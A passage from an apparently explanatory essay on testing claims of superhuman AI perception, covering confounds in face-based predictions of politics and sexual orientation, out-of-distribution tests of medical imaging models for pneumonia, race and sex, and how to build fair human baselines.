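As a rough correction, we can compare only the most liberal quarter of people with the most conservative quarter, in which case an *r* of .22 corresponds to about 66% of pairs classified correctly. This assumes that everyone he left out was in the political middle. If we count only the centrists as the middle and ignore the others, the figure is about 63%. The fairest comparison is with the 68% for matched pairs on the American dating site, since both figures leave out demographics.

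By this estimate, much of the apparent drop comes from changing the question rather than the pictures. The students were mostly liberal, so the bell curves fit them badly and the estimate could be off by several points. The laboratory model was also trained on a tiny fraction as much data. We can't tell from the two studies how much of the profile-picture signal came from presentation, and it may have been less than the raw figures suggest.

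### From students to politicians

Kosinski and colleagues then took the version of the model trained only on white participants and, without retraining it, gave it profile pictures of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions correlated with party at .13, which corresponds to correctly telling the liberal from the conservative in about 57% of pairs. The correlation was .15 in the United States and Canada but only .08 in Britain. It was .12 among women and .10 among men, so the model wasn't relying only on conservative parties having more men.

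This is good evidence that the laboratory result wasn't a fluke of one group of students. The model can't have learned about beards or make-up from pictures that contained neither. But voters and parties choose politicians partly for their looks. If conservative voters prefer candidates with a certain kind of face, the correlation could be stronger among politicians than among the people who elect them.

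Newer AI models can score much higher on politicians, but those scores don't show whether face shape reveals politics. In 2026 a blog post, *I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the party of 76 out of 100 members of Congress from greyscale crops of their official portraits. It got 46 of the 50 Republicans right, but only 30 of the 50 Democrats. The test didn't match the two parties for age, sex or ethnicity, and Claude may have recognised some of the politicians, whose portraits are widely available online.

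### What could still explain the signal

Head tilt is the most serious potential confound. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) note that the average liberal face in the laboratory study had a smaller chin and a lower nose and lips. Tipping the head forward produces the same pattern. They doubt that a typical 19-year-old can hold their chin at exactly 90 degrees on request, and recommend using a bite bar to hold the jaw still.

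Kosinski and colleagues concede that head position may have played some role, but think it was small because it correlated with politics at only .10 in the earlier profile pictures. That is still nearly half of .22. They also averaged each face with its mirror image, which helps when the head is turned to one side but not when it is tilted up or down, because the mirror image has the same tilt.

On the other hand, Andrews and colleagues inferred the tilt from averaged faces without measuring it in anyone. For tilt to have a large effect, liberals and conservatives would also have had to differ fairly consistently in how they held their heads, even with someone checking. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for measuring faces in rare diseases, found that a 25-degree nod shifted the landmarks on computer-generated faces by about 5% of the width of the face. Someone in the laboratory would have noticed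 a nod that large. But the difference to explain is also small. By a bell-curve estimate, the lower faces of the most liberal and most conservative quarters differed in size by about 3%.

*FaceKit* tests whether a facial measurement changes with the angle of the head and whether repeated photographs of the same person give the same result. Both checks would help here, and Kosinski and colleagues could run them without inviting anyone back because they took several pictures of each participant.

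They did test some other explanations among the white participants:

- **Body weight.** Body mass index, calculated from the height and weight that 274 people reported, predicted politics at only .06, which could be chance. Adding it to the face model didn't improve the predictions. That second result is weak evidence, since it is also what we would expect if the model had already picked up weight from the face.
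- **Skin and eye colour.** The average colours of the cheeks and pupils had almost no predictive power (.02). This makes a suntan or a difference in lighting an unlikely explanation, but average colour can't capture acne or skin texture.
- **Expression.** Software looked for six emotions in the neutral faces, and its ratings predicted nothing (.00). A habitual expression, such as a slightly tense mouth, could be too faint for software designed to recognise emotions.
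- **Size of the lower face.** This predicted politics at .11, and conservatives had larger lower faces. It is also the measurement most open to the objection about head tilt.

Social class is harder to rule out, because the study doesn't adjust for family income or education. Richer students may have had better nutrition or more orthodontic work, and their politics may differ for reasons unrelated to their faces. "White" also covers people with ancestors from all over Europe, who may differ slightly in both average face shape and politics. In either case, fixed facial features would be correlated with politics, but the model would be detecting someone's background rather than their political temperament.

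Researchers could repeat the test at several universities, or preferably among adults who aren't students, recording family income and ancestry and photographing every head at the same measured angle. They would need far more than 591 people, because matching on all of these at once would leave very few pairs from a sample that size.

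## Test the unchanged model on new people, places and equipment

When researchers say that they have replicated a result, they may have done one of three things:

- They reran the original code on the original data. This can expose mistakes, such as the sample counts that reanalysts couldn't reproduce from Wang and Kosinski's released data, but it involves no new pictures.
- They retrained, which means that they collected similar pictures and trained a new model by the same method. A good score shows that the new pictures also contain some pattern that matches the labels.
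- They froze the original model and gave it pictures of other people from somewhere else. Only this is an out-of-distribution test.

Retraining can reproduce the original confound, and Leuner's retrained models have this weakness. If straight men on dating sites like to pose in baseball caps, a second team that trains a new model on pictures from another dating site will find the same association with caps.

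Retraining can also hide a contradiction. Suppose one team's violinists have brighter pictures than everyone else because their orchestras use flash, and a second team's violinists have darker ones. Each team trains its own model on brightness and reports an AUC of 70%, which looks like a replication. But the first team's model would still give brighter pictures higher scores, so its AUC on the second team's pictures would be about 30%. A frozen model can't adapt to the new pictures, so testing it on them shows whether the two teams found the same pattern.

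Few studies of faces test an unchanged model on new data. Kosinski and colleagues did so when they gave their laboratory model of politics pictures of politicians. Wang and Kosinski also tried such a test, but left out a group.

### The Facebook test

In Study 5, Wang and Kosinski took their model from the dating site and gave it Facebook pictures of gay men. It told gay Facebook users from heterosexual dating-site users 74% of the time. It told gay Facebook users from gay dating-site users only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. A complete test would have had four groups:

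| | Gay men | Straight men |
|---|---|---|
| Dating site | Included | Included |
| Facebook | Included | Missing |

Wang and Kosinski reasonably took these results as evidence that the model hadn't just learned something peculiar to the dating site. If the model had responded strongly to the website, it should have scored gay men's Facebook pictures differently from gay men's dating pictures, but the scores barely differed. People also choose Facebook pictures with friends and relatives in mind, so this was a real change of setting.

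But the men in the 74% comparison differ in both orientation and website. To conclude that the model would work within Facebook, we have to assume that the website matters as little for straight men as it seems to for gay men. That may be wrong, because straight men on a dating site are trying to attract women and may choose caps, stubble or low camera angles that they wouldn't choose on Facebook. The model could then have learned how straight men look in dating photos, and it would give their ordinary Facebook pictures much the same scores as gay men's.

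The bell-curve formula shows how much depends on the missing group. An AUC of 74% puts the average gay Facebook user about 0.91 standard deviations above the average straight dating-site user. If the average straight Facebook user is $x$ standard deviations above the straight dating-site user, the AUC within Facebook is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.91 - x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Where straight Facebook users score | $x$ | AUC within Facebook |
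|---|---|---|
| Same as straight dating-site users | 0 | 74% |
| Halfway between the two groups | 0.45 | 63% |
| Same as gay Facebook users | 0.91 | 50% |

Wang and Kosinski's two figures fit all three rows. The last row, where the model works only on dating sites, seems less likely than the first, because it would require straight men to change their pictures a great deal between sites while gay men hardly changed theirs. The middle row wouldn't be surprising.

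Filling the gap wouldn't require anyone to prove that particular Facebook users were straight. A random sample of men of similar age and ethnicity would be nearly as good, since most of them would be. If 5% of the sample were gay, a true AUC of 74% would come out as

$$0.95 \times 0.74 + 0.05 \times 0.50 \approx 0.73$$

A harder problem is that researchers can label Facebook users as gay only if their profiles reveal it, and men who are open about their orientation online may present themselves differently from men who aren't.

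### Pneumonia at a new hospital

Medical images make better test cases than faces because their labels usually have a firmer basis, such as a radiologist's report or a patient's recorded sex. Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so running the unchanged model on images from another hospital is a demanding test.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and kept Indiana University's X-rays for testing. The model trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 75% on other NIH X-rays and 70% on Mount Sinai's. The model trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 80% on other Mount Sinai X-rays and 72% on NIH's.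 Neither model did clearly worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from its own hospital system, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a drop.

The model trained on both hospitals seemed much better. Its AUC was 93% on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 82% in Indiana. The reason is that 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's. About 92% of all the pneumonia cases in the two collections therefore came from Mount Sinai, as did only 20% of the other X-rays. Someone who never looked at an X-ray, and simply ranked everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from NIH, would have an AUC of

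$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.92 - 0.20) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues ran this check and got 86% too.

The model did no worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from either of its home hospitals. Its AUC was 82% at Indiana, compared with 81% at Mount Sinai and 73% at NIH when each was tested separately. The 93% for the two home hospitals combined was too high because it included pairs of X-rays that could be ranked correctly just by knowing which hospital each came from.

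They then built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the two home hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 74% | 73% |
| 9% | 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% | 64% |
| 1% | 9% | 81% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 85% | 68% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. Its scores there look worse, although each has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

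A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was wrong for only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

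Testing within one hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether every portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in the emergency department or on the wards. The researchers then looked through the images and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

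Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with COVID-19 models in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The models were highly accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. They blame differences in machines and in how patients were positioned.

### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used models to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans, something nobody expects an X-ray to show. The X-rays came from a large American study of arthritis whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that there were 5,000 X-rays. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the models' accuracy as moderate. Heat maps highlighted parts of the knee as if they were informative.

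Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes the predictions to confounds such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. The models could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans than people near another, a model that recognised the clinic would be better at predicting who eats them.

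When the researchers tried to block one of these cues, the model learned another that it had not used before. Any confound audit that works through a list is therefore seriously limited, because the model may use cues that the researchers haven't thought of. Testing at a new clinic changes many cues at once, including some that are not on the list.

A model that predicts beer drinking from knee images might still do better than chance at a new clinic without having found any trace of beer. Men drink more beer than women on average and usually have larger knees, so a model that used knee size would also work on new patients and new machines.

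### Race from X-rays

A much stranger result held up at new hospitals. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 94% and 99% in three large collections of chest X-rays. When models trained on one collection were tested on the other two, the AUC was still between 96% and 98%. For Asian patients, it was at least 91% in every such test. The AUC of a model for chest CT scans fell further, from 96% to 87% and 90% on two outside collections.

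The researchers tested the obvious confounds separately and in combination. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%, patients' diagnoses gave at most 61%, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined gave 65%. The image models did about as well on X-rays with no recorded disease, and on images from only one type of machine or one hospital location.

One result fits less well. A model trained on data in which disease was equally common in each group had an AUC of only 75%. Balancing a collection usually means discarding many pictures, so the model may have had less to learn from, but the drop is large enough that someone should test whether this explains it.

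Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find where the information was. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, much as blurring does, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models still performed well after heavy low-pass filtering. They also performed well on images that had been high-pass filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the image to four by four pixels left the score above chance, and using only a ninth of the image usually gave almost as good a score as using all of it.

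The filtering shows that the signal is spread through the whole picture, but not that it comes from the body. A difference in exposure or processing would also affect the whole picture. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews an earlier study that predicted race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey.

They also cite William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), the best evidence that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take X-rays. It found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, contributed substantially to the predictions. Testing a frozen model in a new place removes a confound like this only if the new place doesn't share it. Patients who are too ill to stand are usually X-rayed in bed, from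 the front, in almost any hospital. If some groups are more often in that position, a model can use it to predict race even at hospitals that weren't in its training data.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for cues by having AI models describe the differences between two sets of X-rays. They trained a network to predict race, then compared X-rays from the patients it most confidently classed as White with those from the patients it most confidently classed as Asian. The differences included where the tips of tubes and implanted ports lay, and X-rays in the Asian group more often looked normal. These differences don't establish the paper's conclusion that confounds largely drive race prediction, because the network may not have used them. The method can also find only differences that a model can put into words, so it would probably miss a faint pattern spread across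 the whole image. In test cases where the right answer was known, it ranked that answer first only 47% of the time.

A network that can predict race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and measured how well its internal numbers predicted race. The AUC was only 64% at the home hospital and 62% on X-rays from another hospital. The scores in Gichoya and colleagues' study were much higher, but those networks were trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen also tried cropping the X-rays to the lungs, and blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Neither method changed race prediction at the home hospital, so testing only there would have missed their effects. At the other hospital, cropping lowered the AUC from 62% to 59%, and blacking out lowered it to 57%. Cropping left diagnosis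 almost as accurate, but blacking out made it worse.

Other kinds of scan give different results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and these predictions generalized to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly and seemed to depend on known confounds.

Models that predict self-reported race from chest X-rays have passed tests that the pneumonia models failed. More recently, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a general chest X-ray model contained significantly more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. But nobody has shown how much of this information comes from anatomy. Self-reported race is a social category, so a cue that tracks how hospitals treat people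 could also predict it.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, a team led by Ryan Poplin reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph with an AUC of 97%. Eye doctors hadn't known there was any sex difference to look for. The network was trained on about 1.78 million images, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

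Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained a new model and tested it on outside data. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that, after training on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the model was right for 86.5% of held-out photographs and 78.6% of the outside ones. So some of its accuracy depended on the original collection, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

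Researchers have also made progress on finding the cue. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted sex using only measurements a person could make, such as the colour of the retina, the path of its blood vessels, and the shape of the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). In young adults, these measurements gave an AUC of 78%. Women's retinas were greener and bluer in the photographs, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. The colour difference could depend on the camera, but the artery's position probably does not.

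*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) shows a good way to look for such cues. The researchers trained a network on one set of photographs, used heat maps and similar tools to suggest which features it might be using, and measured them. They then checked whether those features differed between men and women in 400 new photographs. If you measure enough features, a few will differ by chance, and new photographs should weed most of those out. The method shows that the remaining differences exist independently of the network, but it doesn't prove that the network uses them.

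*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy*, a 2025 study of diabetic patients, reported scores as good as or better than those of earlier studies with similarly small training sets. It suggests that diabetic eye disease may add further differences between men's and women's retinas. That is worth testing, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the studies used different photographs.

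This claim of superhuman perception has held up about as well as any. The labels are reliable, a model kept most of its advantage on new data, and people can now measure some of the differences. None of the face studies has all three. However, the known features don't fully explain the 97%. The rest could come from subtler anatomy, confounds in the original data collection, or both.

### Extra checks for general-purpose models

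A chatbot that accepts pictures is harder to test. It trained on a large part of the internet, and outsiders rarely know which part, so a picture that is new to the evaluator may not be new to the model. A model can also rely on shortcuts in a task it had no special training for. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), models for detecting a collapsed lung often rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Researchers found much the same in several models that match pictures with text, even though they had given those models no training examples for the task.

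Memory is the most obvious danger. In the blog post about members of Congress, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right party for 76 out of 100 faces. If it had simply recognised 52 of them, and guessed the other 48 at random, it would on average have got

$$52 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 48 = 76$$

It is safer to test the model on new photographs of people who have few or no pictures online than to ask it to name each person and separately score the people it can't name. Chatbots often decline to name people in photographs, and a refusal doesn't mean that the model failed to recognise the face. A model that locates a famous view may have learned it from thousands of captioned pictures, so a fair test of location needs recent, unpublished photographs of ordinary streets and fields.

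Files can also give away the answer. A photograph from a phone often contains the date, the phone model and the exact coordinates where someone took it. The evaluator can remove these by copying only the pixels into a new file with a meaningless name, and can start a new conversation that doesn't reveal where the user lives. It is also useful to run the test with false coordinates in the file. If a photograph of Leeds has coordinates for Lisbon and the model answers "Lisbon", the model was reading the file. Street signs and number plates are part of the picture itself, but people can read them too, so the evaluator should report those photographs separately.

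The last check is to remove the picture. Without pictures, Zech and colleagues got 86% by ranking patients by hospital, and Gichoya and colleagues got 65% when they predicted race from patients' records. For a chatbot, the evaluator can ask the same questions with a blank grey square attached, or with the pictures swapped between questions. A model might name the right country for 60 of 100 holiday photographs, but also for 35 of them when it gets only the question, perhaps because the question mentions a fjord or the model guesses popular destinations. Either way, the fair comparison for the 60 is 35, rather than the roughly one in 200 expected from picking a country at random.

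### What a fall in accuracy shows

When an unchanged model does worse on new data, it may have lost a shortcut it relied on. Or the new patients may have milder disease, the pictures may be blurrier, or the labels may follow different rules. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Differences like these can also raise a score. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on messy labels might do better on an outside collection if a doctor had picked only clear examples.

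The new data can come from the same institution as the old. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 76% on one set of patients and 67% on another set from the same institution, collected over a partly later period. To find out why, they retrained the model on the newer patients and divided the original training data in 200 different ways to see how much the score depended on the division.

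If the unchanged model does badly on the new pictures, training a new model on them can help explain why. If the new model does well, the pictures contain a signal that the old one missed, so the old one had probably learned something specific to its original training pictures. If the new model also does badly, the new pictures may be harder. A different kind of network is unlikely to help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently reliable and the data was the main cause of failure.

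The original signal may therefore be partly real even if the model's score falls, as the retina model illustrates. A model can also keep its score without having found what its makers claim. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

A steady AUC also doesn't mean that a model's cut-off will work for new people. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. At one hospital, no model had a significant race difference in AUC, but 107 had significantly different false alarm rates across races when the same cut-off was used for everyone. An evaluator should therefore keep both the model and its cut-off unchanged, and count the mistakes in each group.

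## Compare the model with people on equal terms

A model that passes all of these tests has probably found a real signal. To call it superhuman, we also need to know how well people do on the same task, and that depends heavily on how researchers test them.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much it matters. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten standard tests for AI models, reduced each question to a choice between two answers, and put them to 100 people online. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too brief for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. Sometimes they read the question before the picture appeared, and sometimes only afterwards. Their accuracy was:

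| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture too |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues also tested 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen beat people who had glimpsed the picture without knowing the question, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time.

One of the ten tests, V\*, has questions about small details in large pictures. Even in the easiest condition, people got only 60.6% of them right, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and nobody could zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that beats people under these conditions may simply have had a better view. An evaluator should let people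 zoom in or shrink the model's copy of the picture.

### Wang and Kosinski's judges

Wang and Kosinski's human judges were online workers who saw two faces from the dating site and chose the one they thought belonged to a gay person. They were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Choosing between two faces is also what an AUC describes, so these scores are in the same units as the model's:

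| | People, one picture | Model, one picture | Model, five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61% | 81% | 91% |
| Women | 54% | 71% | 83% |

The model's widely quoted 91% is not comparable with the human judges' 61%, because the model had five pictures of each man and the judges had one. When the model also has one picture, the gap is 20 points for men instead of 30, and 17 for women instead of 29. People would probably do better with five pictures too.

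They would also do better as a group, because averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual mistakes. Suppose that people rate faces one at a time, and that two people's ratings of faces from the same group correlate at 0.3. By the bell-curve formula, a person who scores 61% alone sees the average gay man and the average straight man as about 0.395 standard deviations apart. For the average of 11 such people, the distance is

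$$0.395 \times \sqrt{\frac{11}{1 + 10 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.655$$

which corresponds to an AUC of about 68%. Adding more people can't raise it beyond about 70%, because they share some of their mistakes.

Evaluators should use a single person's score to test the claim that the model beats a typical person, but a group's score is more relevant to the claim that people can't extract the information at all. They should report both, since in the politics study, whether people seemed to match the algorithm depended on whether the comparison used one rater or 11.

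The judges' biggest disadvantage was that the model had thousands of labelled examples and they had none. They had to rely on what they had picked up in everyday life, and some of that was probably wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' eyeshadow rule was 63% accurate, nine points better than the judges were with women's photographs. The rule was tested on survey answers and might do worse on photographs. Still, the judges could presumably see eyeshadow, but may not have known how much it would help.

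### Sharper sight or more examples

Many violinists have a red mark under the left side of the jaw, where the instrument rests. Anyone can see the mark in a good photograph, but most people wouldn't know what it means. A model that learned the link from thousands of labelled pictures would identify violinists better than most people do, without detecting anything they can't see. Telling people about the mark might remove the model's whole advantage.

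But if the mark were too faint for anyone to see, telling people about it wouldn't help, and the model would detect something they can't.

An intermediate possibility is that people can see every cue but can't combine them well. Nobody can add up 500 weighted numbers in their head, even if each one describes something visible.

An evaluator can test these explanations separately by editing pictures so that they differ only in the suspected cue, then asking people which picture has more of it. If people can't tell, even when they know where to look, the model can detect a difference that they can't see. If they can tell, the evaluator can explain what the cue means and repeat the original task. A large improvement would show that people had mostly lacked this knowledge. If they still do much worse than the model, the model may be combining cues better or using others that the evaluator hasn't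 found.

The medical examples probably include both kinds of advantage. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. But ophthalmologists can see some of the known differences, such as a more oval optic disc in women, so they may have failed partly because nobody had taught them which differences to look for. Gichoya and colleagues' heavily filtered X-rays are better evidence of sharper sight, because the radiologists couldn't even tell that they were X-rays.

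The distinction also matters for privacy, because if the model's advantage is mostly knowledge, a person could learn to make the same inferences without a computer.

### A circular argument

People on a dating site choose pictures to attract partners, so their pictures might reveal more about their sexual orientation than ordinary pictures do. Wang and Kosinski argued that the dating-site pictures weren't unusually revealing, because their human judges had done about as well as people in earlier experiments with other pictures.

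This argument works for cues that people know how to use. If the pictures had been full of rainbow flags, the judges would have scored well above 61%. But Wang and Kosinski's main claim is that the model uses information that people miss, and people's scores can't show how much of that information a picture contains.

Suppose that straight men on dating sites hold their phones slightly lower than gay men do, and that nobody has noticed. A model could learn this habit and score 75% from it alone. The judges would still score 61%, as they would with passport photographs, where the habit can't appear. People's scores therefore become a worse measure of what the pictures reveal as the model uses more cues that people miss. The argument has to assume that such cues are no more common on dating sites than elsewhere, which is the point in dispute.

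A direct test would use two pictures of each person, one from the dating site and one taken by a researcher under standard conditions. If the unchanged model distinguished gay from straight people equally well with both sets, the dating-site pictures would be no more useful to it than the standard ones.

### A better baseline

A fairer version of Wang and Kosinski's experiment would give people a chance to learn. Researchers could divide online workers at random into two groups, show everyone 500 pairs of faces and, after each pair, tell only one group whether they were right. At seven seconds a pair, this would take about an hour.

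Everyone would then judge 50 pairs of people who hadn't appeared in the practice session, and the model would judge the same pairs. Because online workers often earn more by answering quickly, the researchers should pay a bonus for each correct answer. They could also recruit a group of gay men and lesbians, who may have more experience with the task.

How many judgements would it take to show that feedback had raised accuracy from 61% to 65%? The usual formula gives the number for each group:

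$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.61 \times 0.39 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.61)^2} \approx 2{,}280$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

This formula treats every judgement as independent, but 50 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 50 people, because some people are better at the task than others. If their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about seven points, answers from the same person correlate at about 0.02. The researchers then need to multiply the number of judgements by

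$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.02 = 1.98$$

That makes about 4,500 judgements, from 90 people, in each group. At $15 an hour, wages for the whole experiment would be roughly $3,000 before bonuses. Asking each person for 100 answers instead of 50 would still require about 68 people per group. Different people should also see different pairs, because if everyone judged the same 50, the result might depend on those pairs being unusually easy or difficult.

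Telling 65% from the model's 81% takes far fewer judgements, about 120 on each side before the same kind of correction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Wang and Kosinski's model and their judges. More judgements from untrained people would make the 61% more precise, but wouldn't show how well people could do with training.

If trained judges reached 80%, the claim that the model is superhuman at judging men's faces would have little support. A score of 65% would be harder to interpret, because an hour is a short time to learn the skill. Researchers should check whether people were still improving when the practice session ended. They could also train a second version of the model on only the 1,000 faces that people had practised with. Both the model's face-recognition software and the people would have seen many other faces beforehand.

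Papers rarely describe human baselines in enough detail for readers to judge whether they were fair. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests asking AI models questions about pictures. Fifty-two had no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, contains rules that would also suit face studies. Developers should state how they recruited people for the test, how many took part, what qualifications those people had, and what resources they could use. They should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible. A study that compares people with a trained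 classifier should also report the number of pictures per person, the number of labelled examples, any feedback or bonus, and the margin of error for single and pooled judgements.

### Cancer survival from a photograph

A recent medical study has a strong result but no human baseline. The preprint *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (Haugg, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called FAHR-Face. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in October 2026. The researchers first trained the model on more than 40 million ordinary pictures of faces. Huxiu's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that they covered about 75% of each picture and had the model fill in the covered part. They then trained one version to estimate age and another to predict survival from about 34,000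 photographs of cancer patients.

The survival model did well on patients it hadn't trained on. Of the 122 Americans with the highest risk scores, 64 (52.5%) died within 90 days, compared with 20 (2.1%) of the 975 with the lowest scores. When the researchers could tell which of two patients had died first, the model had given that patient the higher risk about 72% of the time.

It also kept some of its predictive power at a clinic in the Netherlands, where Haugg and colleagues tested it on 4,892 patients. Each 0.1 increase in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with an 8.6% higher death rate there, compared with 17% in the United States. Both figures are adjusted for age, sex and cancer site. The American figure is also adjusted for treatment and several other factors, which would normally make it smaller, so the link seems to have been weaker in the Netherlands.

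It is unknown whether the model detects anything that doctors miss. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober of the University of Surrey notes that the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure how fit doctors thought their patients were. The model relied most on the area below the eyes and around the bridge of the nose, which the researchers connect to what doctors call the "look of dying". If that connection is right, the model may be measuring something that experienced doctors already notice.

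*Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who proposes a next experiment. Researchers would make the best prediction possible from what the doctor already knows, then add the face model and see how much the prediction improves. This would show whether the model is useful, but it wouldn't be a fair test of perception, because doctors have medical records and meet their patients in person. A fair test would give both the doctors and the model only the photographs, and let the doctors practise with feedback.

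An overlapping team did compare an earlier tool, FaceAge, with doctors. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) developed it to estimate a person's biological age from a photograph. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tool Reads Faces to Predict Health, Aging, and Cancer Outcomes*, it outperformed clinicians at predicting the short-term life expectancy of patients receiving radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. That result is encouraging, but it may not hold for FAHR-Face, which is a different model. Huxiu also describes a 2026 preprint from Copenhagen, in which a model used phone pictures of 27,660 emergency patients and identified some high-risk patients that the usual triage system had missed. A triage system isn't the same as a doctor looking at the patient's face, so this too leaves open whether the model sees something that doctors can't.

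Sources disagree somewhat about how much pose, lighting and expression affect FAHR-Face's age estimates. In a statement from Mass General Brigham, *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), one of the researchers says the estimates were surprisingly consistent across all three. But Bober says that smiling or a change of lighting shifted them by about two years on average, and sometimes by much more.

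Both descriptions could be accurate. Haugg and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated age between expressions or lighting conditions. But if smiling made half of the people look two years older and the other half two years younger, the average difference would be zero even though every estimate had changed. Two years is a lot for an individual patient, because the researchers treat a five-year gap between estimated and actual age as a warning sign. A doctor can make allowances for a smile, which is another reason to test doctors on the same photographs.

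### Other kinds of seeing

A model that beats people at one visual task may do badly at others that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

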